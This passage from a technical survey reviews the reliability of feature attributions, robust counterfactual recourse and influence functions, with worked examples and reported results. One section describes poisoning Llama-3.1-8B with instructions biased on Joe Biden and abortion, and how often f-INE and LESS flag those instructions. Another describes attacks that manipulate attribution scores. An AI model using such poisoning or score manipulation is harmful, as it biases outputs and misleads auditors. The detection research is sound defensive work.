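An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and the neighbourhood 0.9 to 1.1. Model A's score is $f(x) = x$. Model B's score rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with slope −1, so it is also 1 at the input. Within the neighbourhood, raising the feature raises A's score and lowers B's, but by completeness the attribution is $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ for both.

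The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where the features were single pixels.

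The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it as proof that explainers must disagree. It does not apply to linear models, for which most methods give the right answer. Nor does it cover LIME, which is neither complete nor dependent on a distant baseline, or the gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes. SHAP remains a valid way to divide the difference between a score and the background average among the features, but it is a mistake to read that division as a prediction of what changing a feature would do.

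A reliable gradient can still contain little information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it narrows down the model's behaviour more than the prediction alone does. The gradient of a piecewise constant model, such as a decision tree, does not meet this requirement.

The theorem also leaves open the option of testing the change directly. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ with probability of at least

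$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give 92% for one feature. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also needs a known limit on how steep the score can be, which a random forest lacks because its score jumps. For an analyst with a question about one feature of one flow, a handful of direct queries may still be both cheaper and more reliable than a full attribution, provided the altered flows are possible.

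## Whether counterfactual explanations remain valid

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check than a feature attribution because anyone with access to the model can run the proposed input through it and see whether the decision changes. Researchers call a counterfactual "recourse" when it is offered as advice. But people may act on that advice months later, when the model or their own circumstances may have changed.

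The explainer looks for the cheapest change that reverses the decision. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, write the search problem as

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; c(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(z) \neq M(x)$$

where $M(z)$ is the model's decision on input $z$ and $c$ is the cost of the change, usually a distance. An exact solution is practical only for some kinds of model. For a model with gradients, explainers usually minimise $\ell(f(z), t) + \lambda\, c(x, z)$ instead. The loss $\ell$ shrinks as the score $f(z)$ approaches the target $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the cost matters.

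The counterfactual that requires the smallest change lies at the decision boundary. If it lay deeper inside the approved region, a slightly smaller change would also work. It has no margin, so a small shift in the wrong direction invalidates it.

Suppose a lender approves a loan if $2a + b \ge 10$, and an applicant at $(3, 2)$ scores 8. The nearest counterfactual, $(3.8, 2.4)$, is 0.89 away and scores exactly 10. If retraining lowers the weight on $a$ from 2 to 1.95, the same point scores 9.81 and the lender refuses the loan. To guard against a drop of up to 0.05 in both weights, the explainer can require $1.95a + 0.95b \ge 10$. The nearest point is then about $(3.93, 2.45)$, which is 1.04 away, so the applicant has to change 16% more.

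### A changed model

Jiang and colleagues call a counterfactual robust to model change if it still produces the intended decision after any sufficiently small change to the model. The usual measure is validity after retraining, the share of counterfactuals that still reverse the decision after the model is retrained.

The share of counterfactuals that remain valid depends heavily on how the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, trained five small neural networks on each of four tabular datasets. They used each of eight methods to generate one counterfactual per rejected case, then tested each counterfactual on 200 altered versions of the network. The alterations included new random starting weights, resampled training data, flipped labels, a different architecture and small random changes to the parameters.

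On breast-cancer data, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' gradient search remained valid after small parameter changes, but only 50% did after retraining from new starting weights. Points on the boundary would have about 50% validity if retraining were equally likely to move the boundary either way. For APΔS, which certifies counterfactuals against random parameter changes of bounded size, validity fell from 94% to 11%. A figure that far below half suggests that the search found places where one network's boundary happened to bulge towards the input and other networks' boundaries did not.

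The small parameter changes altered only 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.92% for retraining on resampled data. A certificate against such small changes is therefore weak protection against ordinary retraining. RNCE certifies counterfactuals against every parameter change within a small interval, and at least 95% of its counterfactuals remained valid under every kind of change. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, since the certificate does not cover retraining.

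Measures of validity after retraining also leave out counterfactuals that never worked on the original model. ROAR, an early robust method, searches for a counterfactual that remains valid under the worst change to a linear model. For a neural network, it uses a linear approximation from LIME. On wine-quality data, only 72.8% of ROAR's proposals reversed the original network's decision. Of those, 93.1% still worked after the network changed, so 67.8% of requests produced a counterfactual that worked both before and after.

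### Several equally accurate models

A lender may have several models that are about equally accurate but give different predictions for individual applicants, a situation called predictive multiplicity. A counterfactual is robust to predictive multiplicity if all the models, or a chosen subset of them, accept it. Joint validity is the share of counterfactuals that every model accepts.

Suppose the lender in the example has a second model, which approves the loan if $a + 2b \ge 9$. Its nearest counterfactual is $(3.4, 2.8)$, also at a distance of 0.89. Each model rejects the other's counterfactual. The nearest point that both accept is $(3.67, 2.67)$, at a distance of 0.94. An applicant who can move at most 0.90 could satisfy either model but not both at once.

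Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, published a method in November 2026 for sets that mix different types of model, such as logistic regressions and neural networks. It fixes a budget $\delta$ and looks for the point that does best on the least favourable model:

$$\min_{x}\; \max_{h \in H}\; \ell(h(x), 1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x_0, x) \le \delta$$

where $x_0$ is the applicant's current position, $H$ is the set of models and 1 stands for approval. The method, ORPM, starts by giving every model equal weight. In each round it finds the point within the budget that has the lowest weighted loss, then increases the weights of the models with the highest loss at that point. After the last round it returns the average of all the points, or, for decision trees, the best single point.

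If losses lie between 0 and 1 and each round's search is exact, the result after $T$ rounds with $n$ models is within $2\sqrt{\ln n / T}$ of the optimum. For 24 models and 200 rounds this bound is 0.25, which is too loose to be very useful. The bound applies to a random choice among the points, and to their average only if the losses are convex, as they can be for linear models. An applicant facing neural networks or trees needs a single recommendation, and the evidence for single recommendations is experimental.

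Jabbari compared ORPM with what is achievable at all. These are the success rates on German credit data with a budget of 2, measured as distance after standardising the features:

| Requirement | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| One model accepts (average over models) | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Every model accepts some point, possibly a different one | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| Every model accepts the same point | 57.2% | 53.4% |
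| ORPM's point is accepted by every model | 57.1% | 53.4% |

ORPM almost always found a common point when one existed. With linear models, most of the drop occurs because some models are hard to satisfy even alone. Nearly every tree model can be satisfied separately, but requiring a single point for all of them lowers the rate by 41 percentage points. Raising the budget to 3 increased the rate for trees to 90.9%.

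A counterfactual that satisfies a known set of models may still fail on the next one. Jabbari generated counterfactuals for 12 neural networks and tested them on 50 others. On data about criminal reoffending, with a budget of 3, the closest point that all 12 accepted was jointly valid for 92% of cases on the original networks and 0% on the new ones. This is the boundary problem again, because that point lies on the edge of the region where the models agree. ORPM, which uses the whole budget to raise the lowest score, was jointly valid for 92% of cases on the original networks and 90% on the new ones. But on a larger credit dataset with linear models, ORPM's joint validity fell from 100% on the original models to 0% on new ones, while a method designed for linear models kept 99%.

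### Imprecise execution

People rarely hit a recommended target exactly. Jiang and colleagues define robustness to noisy execution as $M(x') = M(x' + \sigma)$ for any small error $\sigma$. One measure is the invalidation rate, the expected share of such errors that change the model's decision. If the point lies on a straight boundary and errors are equally likely in either direction, the rate is one half. In the loan example, tolerating a shortfall of 0.05 in both $a$ and $b$ means aiming for a score of 10.15, which raises the distance from 0.89 to 0.96.

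Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, describe the possible errors as a box around the counterfactual, with separate limits for each feature. They annotated five datasets with plausible mishaps. For example, a borrower might save 10% more or less than intended, and a defendant might be up to two years older by the time of the decision because of court delays.

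An ordinary search sometimes found the same counterfactual as a search that accounted for these mishaps. With a random forest, the two searches gave the same result in 54% of cases on house prices, 27% on credit, 26% on productivity, 6% on reoffending and 0% on income. With a neural network, the range was 0% to 69%. These figures probably understate how often ordinary counterfactuals remain valid, since a counterfactual can withstand most mishaps without being the one the robust search selects.

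Virgolin and Fracaros also separate the features that the person is told to change from those that should stay the same. Setbacks in the first group always move away from the target, so the search can directly include the extra change needed to make up for the largest one. For the second group, a general model might return the unwanted outcome at any point in the box of possible perturbations, and the explainer can only test a sample of points. Virgolin and Fracaros used 64. Protecting against setbacks in the first group was more reliable and needed less computation. A counterfactual that depends on many other features staying the same is therefore riskier than its distance alone would indicate.

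### A slightly different starting point

Two similar applicants who receive the same decision should get similar advice. This property is the counterfactual version of attribution stability. Its usual measure is local instability, the expected distance between the counterfactual for an input and the counterfactual for a slightly altered copy of that input.

Suppose another lender approves anyone whose $a$ or $b$ reaches 5. The nearest counterfactual raises $a$ for an applicant at $(3.0, 2.9)$ and $b$ for one at $(2.9, 3.0)$. The applicants are only 0.14 apart, but their counterfactuals are 2.97 apart. With the same kind of rule, counterfactuals in the reverse direction can be stable. For example, if an alarm fires when either of two readings is too high, silencing it means lowering both readings to the threshold.

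Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues proved in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) that for a linear classifier with $d$ features, adding independent noise of variance 1 to every feature moves the closest counterfactual by an expected squared distance of $d - 1$. They interpret this growth with $d$ as a curse of dimensionality. However, the noise moves the input by an expected squared distance of $d$, so the counterfactual moves slightly less than the input. The theorem is therefore better evidence that linear models give stable counterfactuals than that high dimensionality makes them unstable.

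Their experiments compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which the search restricts to regions where the training data are dense. On a wine dataset, plausibility reduced the median distance between the counterfactuals for an input and its noisy version from about 10 to about 2 for all three classifiers. On breast-cancer and handwritten-digit data, the reduction was only 4% to 14%. The comparison includes pairs where the noise changed the classifier's decision. As with attributions, an explainer that gave everyone the same answer would have no instability.

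A model's owner can also create this instability deliberately. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained neural networks for which gradient-based searches found recourse that required much smaller changes from one group of people than from another. The size of the required changes shifted sharply when the input was altered slightly, so an auditor who looked only at the counterfactuals for the original input could miss the easier recourse. Jiang and colleagues list the suggested defences: starting the search from random points, searching over fewer features and using a smaller model.

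### Three remedies and their price

Worst-case optimisation assumes that an adversary picks the least favourable model within a set limit, and finds the cheapest point that survives. For a linear model with weights $w$, the result depends on how the limit is defined:

$$\min_{\|w' - w\|_\infty \le \alpha} w'^\top x = w^\top x - \alpha \sum_i |x_i|, \qquad \min_{\|w' - w\|_1 \le \alpha} w'^\top x = w^\top x - \alpha \max_i |x_i|$$

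The first limit lets every weight change by up to $\alpha$. The second limits the total change to $\alpha$, and the adversary does best by changing a single weight by the full $\alpha$. In the loan example with $\alpha = 0.05$, the distance is 1.04 under the first limit and 0.98 under the second.

*Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) uses the observation about a single weight to split the problem into $2d$ easier ones, which it can solve exactly for linear models. The paper states the theorem for a family of limits, but the argument works only for the limit on total change. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, for instance, spreading the change over both weights lowers the score of $(3.8, 2.4)$ by 0.22, while changing one weight lowers it by 0.19. The error does not affect the paper's experiments, which limit total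 change.

Here the price of recourse is the loss on the worst-case model plus $\lambda$ times the distance. For a neural network on German credit data, the price in one setting was 1.60 with a limit on the total change in parameters and 65.52 with a limit on the change in each parameter. For the same limit $\alpha$, the second kind allows far more models, many of which no retraining would produce, so the higher figure does not show that robustness requires such a high price.

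A simpler method is to add a safety margin by setting a higher target score than the model requires. In the loan example, a target of 10.32 gives the same protection as the worst-case calculation at practically the same distance. For a neural network, a high score at one point is not enough, because the score may drop sharply nearby. RobX therefore samples points around the candidate and requires a high average score with little variation. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, at least 99.4% of RobX's counterfactuals remained valid for every dataset and kind of change.

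RobX's strictest setting also produced the most distant counterfactuals. On a dataset of home-equity loans, tightening its threshold raised the average distance from 0.959 to 1.367 with almost no gain in validity, so an operator should test a moderate margin first. Distance alone also does not make a counterfactual robust. Recommending the nearest approved training example produced counterfactuals about as distant as those from the robust methods, but they were 12 to 18 percentage points less robust on three of the four datasets.

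Exact integer programming expresses the model as constraints, with yes-or-no variables for facts such as which leaf of a decision tree the input reaches. A solver can then prove that a counterfactual makes the smallest possible change to the input, or that no counterfactual exists. These problems are generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. However, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware have made integer-programming solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

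An exact method can also guarantee that a counterfactual holds across a whole region of inputs. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs yes if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. From $(1, 0, 0)$, setting $x_3$ to 1 changes the output to yes regardless of the other two features, while setting $x_2$ to 1 does so only if $x_1$ stays at 1. The paper's explainer lists both the features to change and those that must stay fixed, so an applicant would know what can safely vary. The guarantee covers only the current model, so retraining can still invalidate it.

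Sometimes no counterfactual exists within the budget, or the search returns one that nobody could carry out. ROAR and the method of Kyaw and colleagues do not enforce rules such as "exactly one marital status", so the user has to round the result to a possible value afterwards. On German credit data, this rounding made the highest levels of validity unattainable. A larger budget does not always increase validity. For 12 decision trees predicting income, ORPM's joint validity stayed at 43.5% when Jabbari raised the budget from 5 to 10.

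The burden can also differ by age. On the larger credit dataset, the success rate for people under 40 was 6.7 percentage points lower than for older people when one tree had to accept the counterfactual, and 29.5 percentage points lower when 12 trees had to accept the same one.

### How long the search takes

Gradient search can be fast on a small model. Wachter and colleagues' method took a median of 0.0036 seconds in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark, which ran on a laptop. But the search has to repeat its updates for each input, and a long time series can require thousands of them.

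An amortised explainer is a second model, trained in advance to output an explanation in a single pass, which avoids repeating the search for each input. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) reports that its generator needs only milliseconds per counterfactual. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes another amortised explainer that was over 100 times faster than the fastest competing method, after 3 to 15 minutes of training for each split of the data. Some generators still search for each input. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports times of up to about 2.5 seconds for counterfactuals on medical data.

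| Method | Time per counterfactual | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.0036 s (median) | Kostrzewa and Zięba |
| ROAR with LIME | 0.074 s (median) | Kostrzewa and Zięba |
| ROAR | 0.3–1.5 s (averages) | Kyaw and colleagues |
| Exact worst case, every weight may change | 0.0001 s (average) | Kyaw and colleagues |
| Exact worst case, limited total change | 188 s and 668 s (averages) | Kyaw and colleagues |
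| APΔS | 2.6 s (median) | Kostrzewa and Zięba |
| Exact solver, one guaranteed region | 0.5 s (median), 2.1 s (mean) | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Amortised generator, time series | milliseconds | *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* |

Gradient search, the fast worst-case method and the amortised generators could comfortably answer within a second on models of the size tested. ROAR usually could, and the exact solver often could. However, the exact solver's mean time is four times its median, so some requests take much longer, and a live system would need a faster fallback. Finding every closest counterfactual can take longer still. Ignatiev and colleagues reached their 300-second limit in 428 of 3,755 cases. ORPM on decision trees is also too slow, since Jabbari allowed up to one second for each of 100 rounds.

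Amortisation moves computation to an earlier training stage. In the recommender-system benchmark *From Top-1 to Top-K* (2026), the pretrained explainers produced explanations almost immediately, but one of them ran out of memory on two datasets. A generator trained on the old model may produce invalid counterfactuals after the model is replaced, so the operator would have to retrain it too. Checking each counterfactual on the current model takes only one more forward pass and identifies the invalid ones.

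### Should a counterfactual outlive its model?

Arguably, a counterfactual should change when the model does. The point $(3.8, 2.4)$ was correct under the original lending rule. After the weight falls to 1.95, the nearest approved point is 0.98 away, and an explainer that kept returning the old point would be wrong. The robust recommendation at 1.04 is already inaccurate in another sense, because it exceeds what the current rule requires. The ordinary counterfactual is more useful to someone who only wants to understand the decision.

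The usual reply is that people act on a counterfactual as if it were a promise. Jiang and colleagues describe an applicant who is refused on a salary of £50,000, learns that £55,000 would be enough, reaches that salary and expects approval. That expectation seems reasonable, but none of the studies in their survey tested it with users.

Even if people treat the advice as a promise, the lender could keep it without a robust counterfactual by honouring the old rule for a fixed period. The applicant would then need to move only 0.89, and the lender would take the risk of approving someone whom the new model would refuse. Robust recourse instead requires the applicant to do 16% more in case the model changes.

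The same distinction applies in network security. An analyst who asks why an alert fired needs to know the decision boundary of the classifier now running. If an automatic system turns the counterfactual into a firewall rule, as Galwaduge and Samarabandu propose, the rule may stay in force after the classifier is retrained, so a margin from the boundary is worth its drawbacks.

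## Stability and cost of tracing decisions to training examples

An influence score estimates how a model's output for a given input would have differed without one of its training examples, whereas a counterfactual changes the input and keeps the same model. An analyst facing a run of false alarms could use influence scores to look for mislabelled flows in the classifier's training data, and an investigator could use them to look for examples planted by an attacker.

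### From retraining to a formula

Training picks the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i, \theta)$. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, set out the derivation that Koh and Liang use. Give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient is again zero:

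$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Now expand this around the old minimum, where $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, and drop the smaller terms. This leaves $H(\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the parameters move by $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z, \hat\theta)$. Multiplying that movement by the gradient of the loss on a test input gives the change in the test loss:

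$$\ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{-z}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\; g_{\text{test}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, g_z$$

The training gradient $g_z$ measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a parameter change, which is large in directions that the training data constrain only loosely. The test gradient $g_{\text{test}}$ converts the parameter change into a change in test loss. A positive result means the example helped, because the test loss would rise without it.

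The formula is easy to check on a model that is simply the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The mean, 4, minimises the average of the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ over the four numbers. The gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 10 shifts the mean by $-6/4$, a drop of 1.5. The true drop is 2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The prediction is 25% too small because the formula divides by four when only three numbers are left, but with 1,000 numbers the error would be only 0.1%.

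The last step, from parameters to test loss, adds another error. For a test value of 1, the formula predicts that the loss falls by 4.5, but it actually falls by 4. For a test value of 3, the formula predicts a fall of 1.5, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot be negative. The true change is zero, since the mean moves from one above 3 to one below it.

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum and that training has reached it. Regularised logistic regression satisfies both conditions. A deep network has many minima, training usually stops before reaching one, and the Hessian may have no inverse. Explainers add a damping term $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal, and often replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative in any direction.

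### Do the scores predict retraining?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and a network small enough to calculate the exact Hessian. To get the ground truth, they removed one example at a time and continued training from the trained parameters.

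With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, the scores ranked the examples almost exactly as retraining did (Spearman correlation 0.97). The correlation was only 0.51 when weight decay was removed. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

They then tested image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, using the 40 highest-scoring training examples for each test image. These are the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest:

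| Network | MNIST, hardest test image | MNIST, median test image | CIFAR-10, hardest test image | CIFAR-10, median test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The general decline with depth is clear, but each figure comes from one test image and 40 training examples, so chance alone could explain differences of 0.1 or 0.2. Weight decay did not always help, as VGG13's correlation for the hardest CIFAR-10 image was higher without it, at 0.73.

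On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. Basu and colleagues also continued training for the same two epochs without removing anything, and the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by nearly that much, so the correlations may be low only because the ground truth was mostly noise.

Epifano and colleagues focus on this validation problem. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. However, they retrained and scored only the network's last layer, and the loss is convex in that layer's parameters when the features are fixed. This makes their experiment a weak test of whether depth matters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their correlations fell sharply for the larger networks.

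Their other two objections are stronger. In one comparison, a small Iris network and an MNIST network both had a rank correlation of about 0.85, but the predicted and true changes in loss matched well only for Iris. When they retrained the MNIST network from its finished parameters, the test loss fluctuated, which suggests the network left its original minimum. They conclude that the tests are flawed and so give no evidence that the scores are inaccurate. That is fair, but the flaws also weaken the evidence that the scores are accurate.

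### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reach a more useful conclusion. They divide the gap between the scores and retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while the formula starts from the finished ones.
2. Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
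3. If training had not finished, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. The computer only approximates the inverse Hessian.

For neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues do not regard these as errors, because they change the question. The scores closely match a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function:

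$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ denotes the parameters when training stopped. The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data ($D_i$ is a distance suited to the loss). The second term rewards doing worse on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. Together, the terms make the existing model forget one example while changing as little else as possible.

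For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, this gives 2 when $\lambda = 0$, the same as retraining. With $\lambda = 1$ it gives 3.14, so the damping more than halves the shift.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The table lists the rank correlation between the influence scores and three versions of the truth:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the finished parameters | Response function |
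|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

This interpretation has become standard. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence on the response function. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the response function as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance.

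Whether answering the new question is enough depends on the use. An engineer looking for mislabelled flows needs a list of examples worth checking, which the response function can supply. An investigator who wants to claim that an alert would not have fired without certain training data needs to know the result of retraining without that data, and the first column shows almost no relationship between the scores and that result.

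### When retraining gives a different answer each time

Even perfect retraining does not give a single answer, because training starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a digit classifier twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. An image with a high influence score when it came first had a much lower one when it came second.

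Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often noise in training hides the true effect of removing an example. They trained small networks ten times with each training example and ten times without it, and took the last five versions from each run. Then they tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. With random starting parameters, the average p-value for the true effect was 0.33 on 150 MNIST images and 0.69 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, both above the usual 0.05 threshold for a real effect.

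Fixing the starting parameters and varying only the order of the data lowered the averages to 0.025 and 0.49. The problem may be worse than these figures show, because the test treats all 2,500 pairings of 50 models with 50 others as independent, which exaggerates the significance of effects.

A stable score isn't necessarily accurate either. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Grad-Cos, which leaves out the Hessian and measures the angle between the training and test gradients. They call it overconfident because its average p-value on MNIST was 0.003, compared with 0.33 for the true effect. None of the tested scores correlated with the true effect when both were averaged, although the scores did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the example. A minority of training and test pairs had a consistent true effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting influence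 scores only for those pairs. Finding them requires the repeated retraining that the scores were meant to avoid.

Two proposals from 2025 build the randomness into the definition. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, observe that a dataset determines a distribution of possible models, and define an example's influence as the difference between two such distributions:

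$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(\text{outputs when training with } z,\; \text{outputs when training without } z\big)$$

$\Delta$ can be the difference in means, the difference in variance or a distance between the whole distributions, and the choice can change how training examples rank. In a small regression problem, one data point had the largest effect on the average prediction. Removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the prediction vary much more from run to run. The neighbour would rank low on an ordinary influence score, but it may matter more than the first point to an operator who retrains regularly.

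Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate these differences by tracking throughout training how sensitive the parameters are to each example's weight. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this sensitivity approaches the ordinary influence formula after long training, even if the loss is not bowl-shaped. This may explain why the formula often works better than its original derivation suggests.

Panda and colleagues instead define influence through a hypothesis test. Suppose someone sees the trained model's result on a test input and has to guess whether a given example was in the training data. If the guesser raises false alarms at rate $\alpha$ and misses at rate $\beta$, the influence is

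$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

$\mu$ is 0 if guessing is no better than a coin flip, and about 2 if both error rates are 16%. The definition accounts for how reliable an effect is as well as its average size. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful data points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who can retrain only once should remove the first.

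Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm instead collects gradient similarities at many points during one run, and trains a second model alongside to cancel shared trends. Its score is the largest $\mu$ over all possible decision thresholds, so even an example with no influence will usually get a nonzero score.

### Finding mislabelled and poisoned examples

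Influence scores can help clean training data even when they predict the effects of retraining badly. The usual way to find mislabelled examples is self-influence, which uses the same example as both the training and the test input. A mislabelled example tends to have high self-influence because little else in the data supports its label. When Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the MNIST images, f-INE found them about as well as TracIn, which adds up gradient products during training, and somewhat better than ordinary influence functions.

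Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, found 94.1% of wrong labels by checking the 20% of training examples with the highest self-influence. They also proved that self-influence limits how far a ranking can shift when the training data change slightly. Using a new measure of changes to the data, they could certify the order of 68.7% of pairs of training examples for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% using the ordinary measure. These figures are not directly comparable because the two measures define a small change differently. The certificate assumes a fixed trained network, so it does not cover retraining that ends in a different minimum.

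Deliberate poisoning is harder to find because the examples can look normal. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden, and 50 about abortion, to a set of clean instructions, then trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on the combined set. The model gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion. For Biden, f-INE placed over 60% of the poisoned instructions in the top fifth of its ranking. LESS, a version of TracIn for language models, placed 44% there, and a random ranking would place 20%.

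The scores also varied much less across three training runs than LESS scores did. But a reviewer would have to read a fifth of the training set and would still miss up to 40% of the poisoned instructions. The test used questions about the targeted subject, so the reviewer would also need to know or guess what the attacker was trying to influence.

### Manipulating the scores

An attacker can interfere with these explanations at several points, including the test input. Ghorbani and colleagues, who also attacked saliency maps, made small changes to test images that altered which training images influence functions ranked highest, without changing the predicted class. Every influence score depends on the gradient of the loss at the test image, so changing the direction of that gradient can reorder the whole list without any change to the model or its training data.

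Data suppliers have a financial motive to manipulate attribution scores when their pay depends on them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a scheme that pays suppliers whenever their examples are among the most influential for a validation input. A dishonest supplier makes barely visible changes to real examples before submitting them. A supplier that knew the kind of data and training method used could raise its share of the payments to between 200% and 456% of the honest level. A different attack, which only needed to query an earlier version of the model, raised the share to between 185% and 643%. It exploits the tendency of influence functions to give unusual examples high scores, which also makes these functions useful for finding wrong labels.

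The party that trains the model can also manipulate influence scores. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) trained a slightly different model to make a chosen example rank first, without changing the training data or the influence calculation. Their models were linear classifiers on top of a fixed image network. The attack succeeded for 64% to 88% of target examples, depending on the dataset, and lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. They also prove that the attack cannot work on some examples, whatever the model.

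An auditor who sees only the model and its accuracy would struggle to notice this. Publishing false scores would be easier to catch, because genuine scores from a linear model follow a pattern that an auditor can check with a modest number of test inputs. To check the training itself, an auditor needs access to the training process or its logs.

These payment attacks raise an example's influence, whereas someone who plants poisoned data would want to lower it. The attacks' success rates therefore do not measure how easily a poisoner could hide.

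### Why queries are slow

A single query compares the test gradient with the gradient of every training example. GPT-2 small is a tiny language model by current standards, with 124 million parameters, but one full gradient still takes about 0.5 GB at ordinary precision. Storing the gradients for 233,000 training sequences would take about 115 TB, and the full Hessian would have more than $10^{16}$ entries.

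One option is to recompute the training examples' gradients for every batch of queries. EK-FAC does this, and makes the inverse Hessian manageable by building each layer's curvature from much smaller matrices. The other option is to compute the gradients once, compress them and store them on disk as an index.

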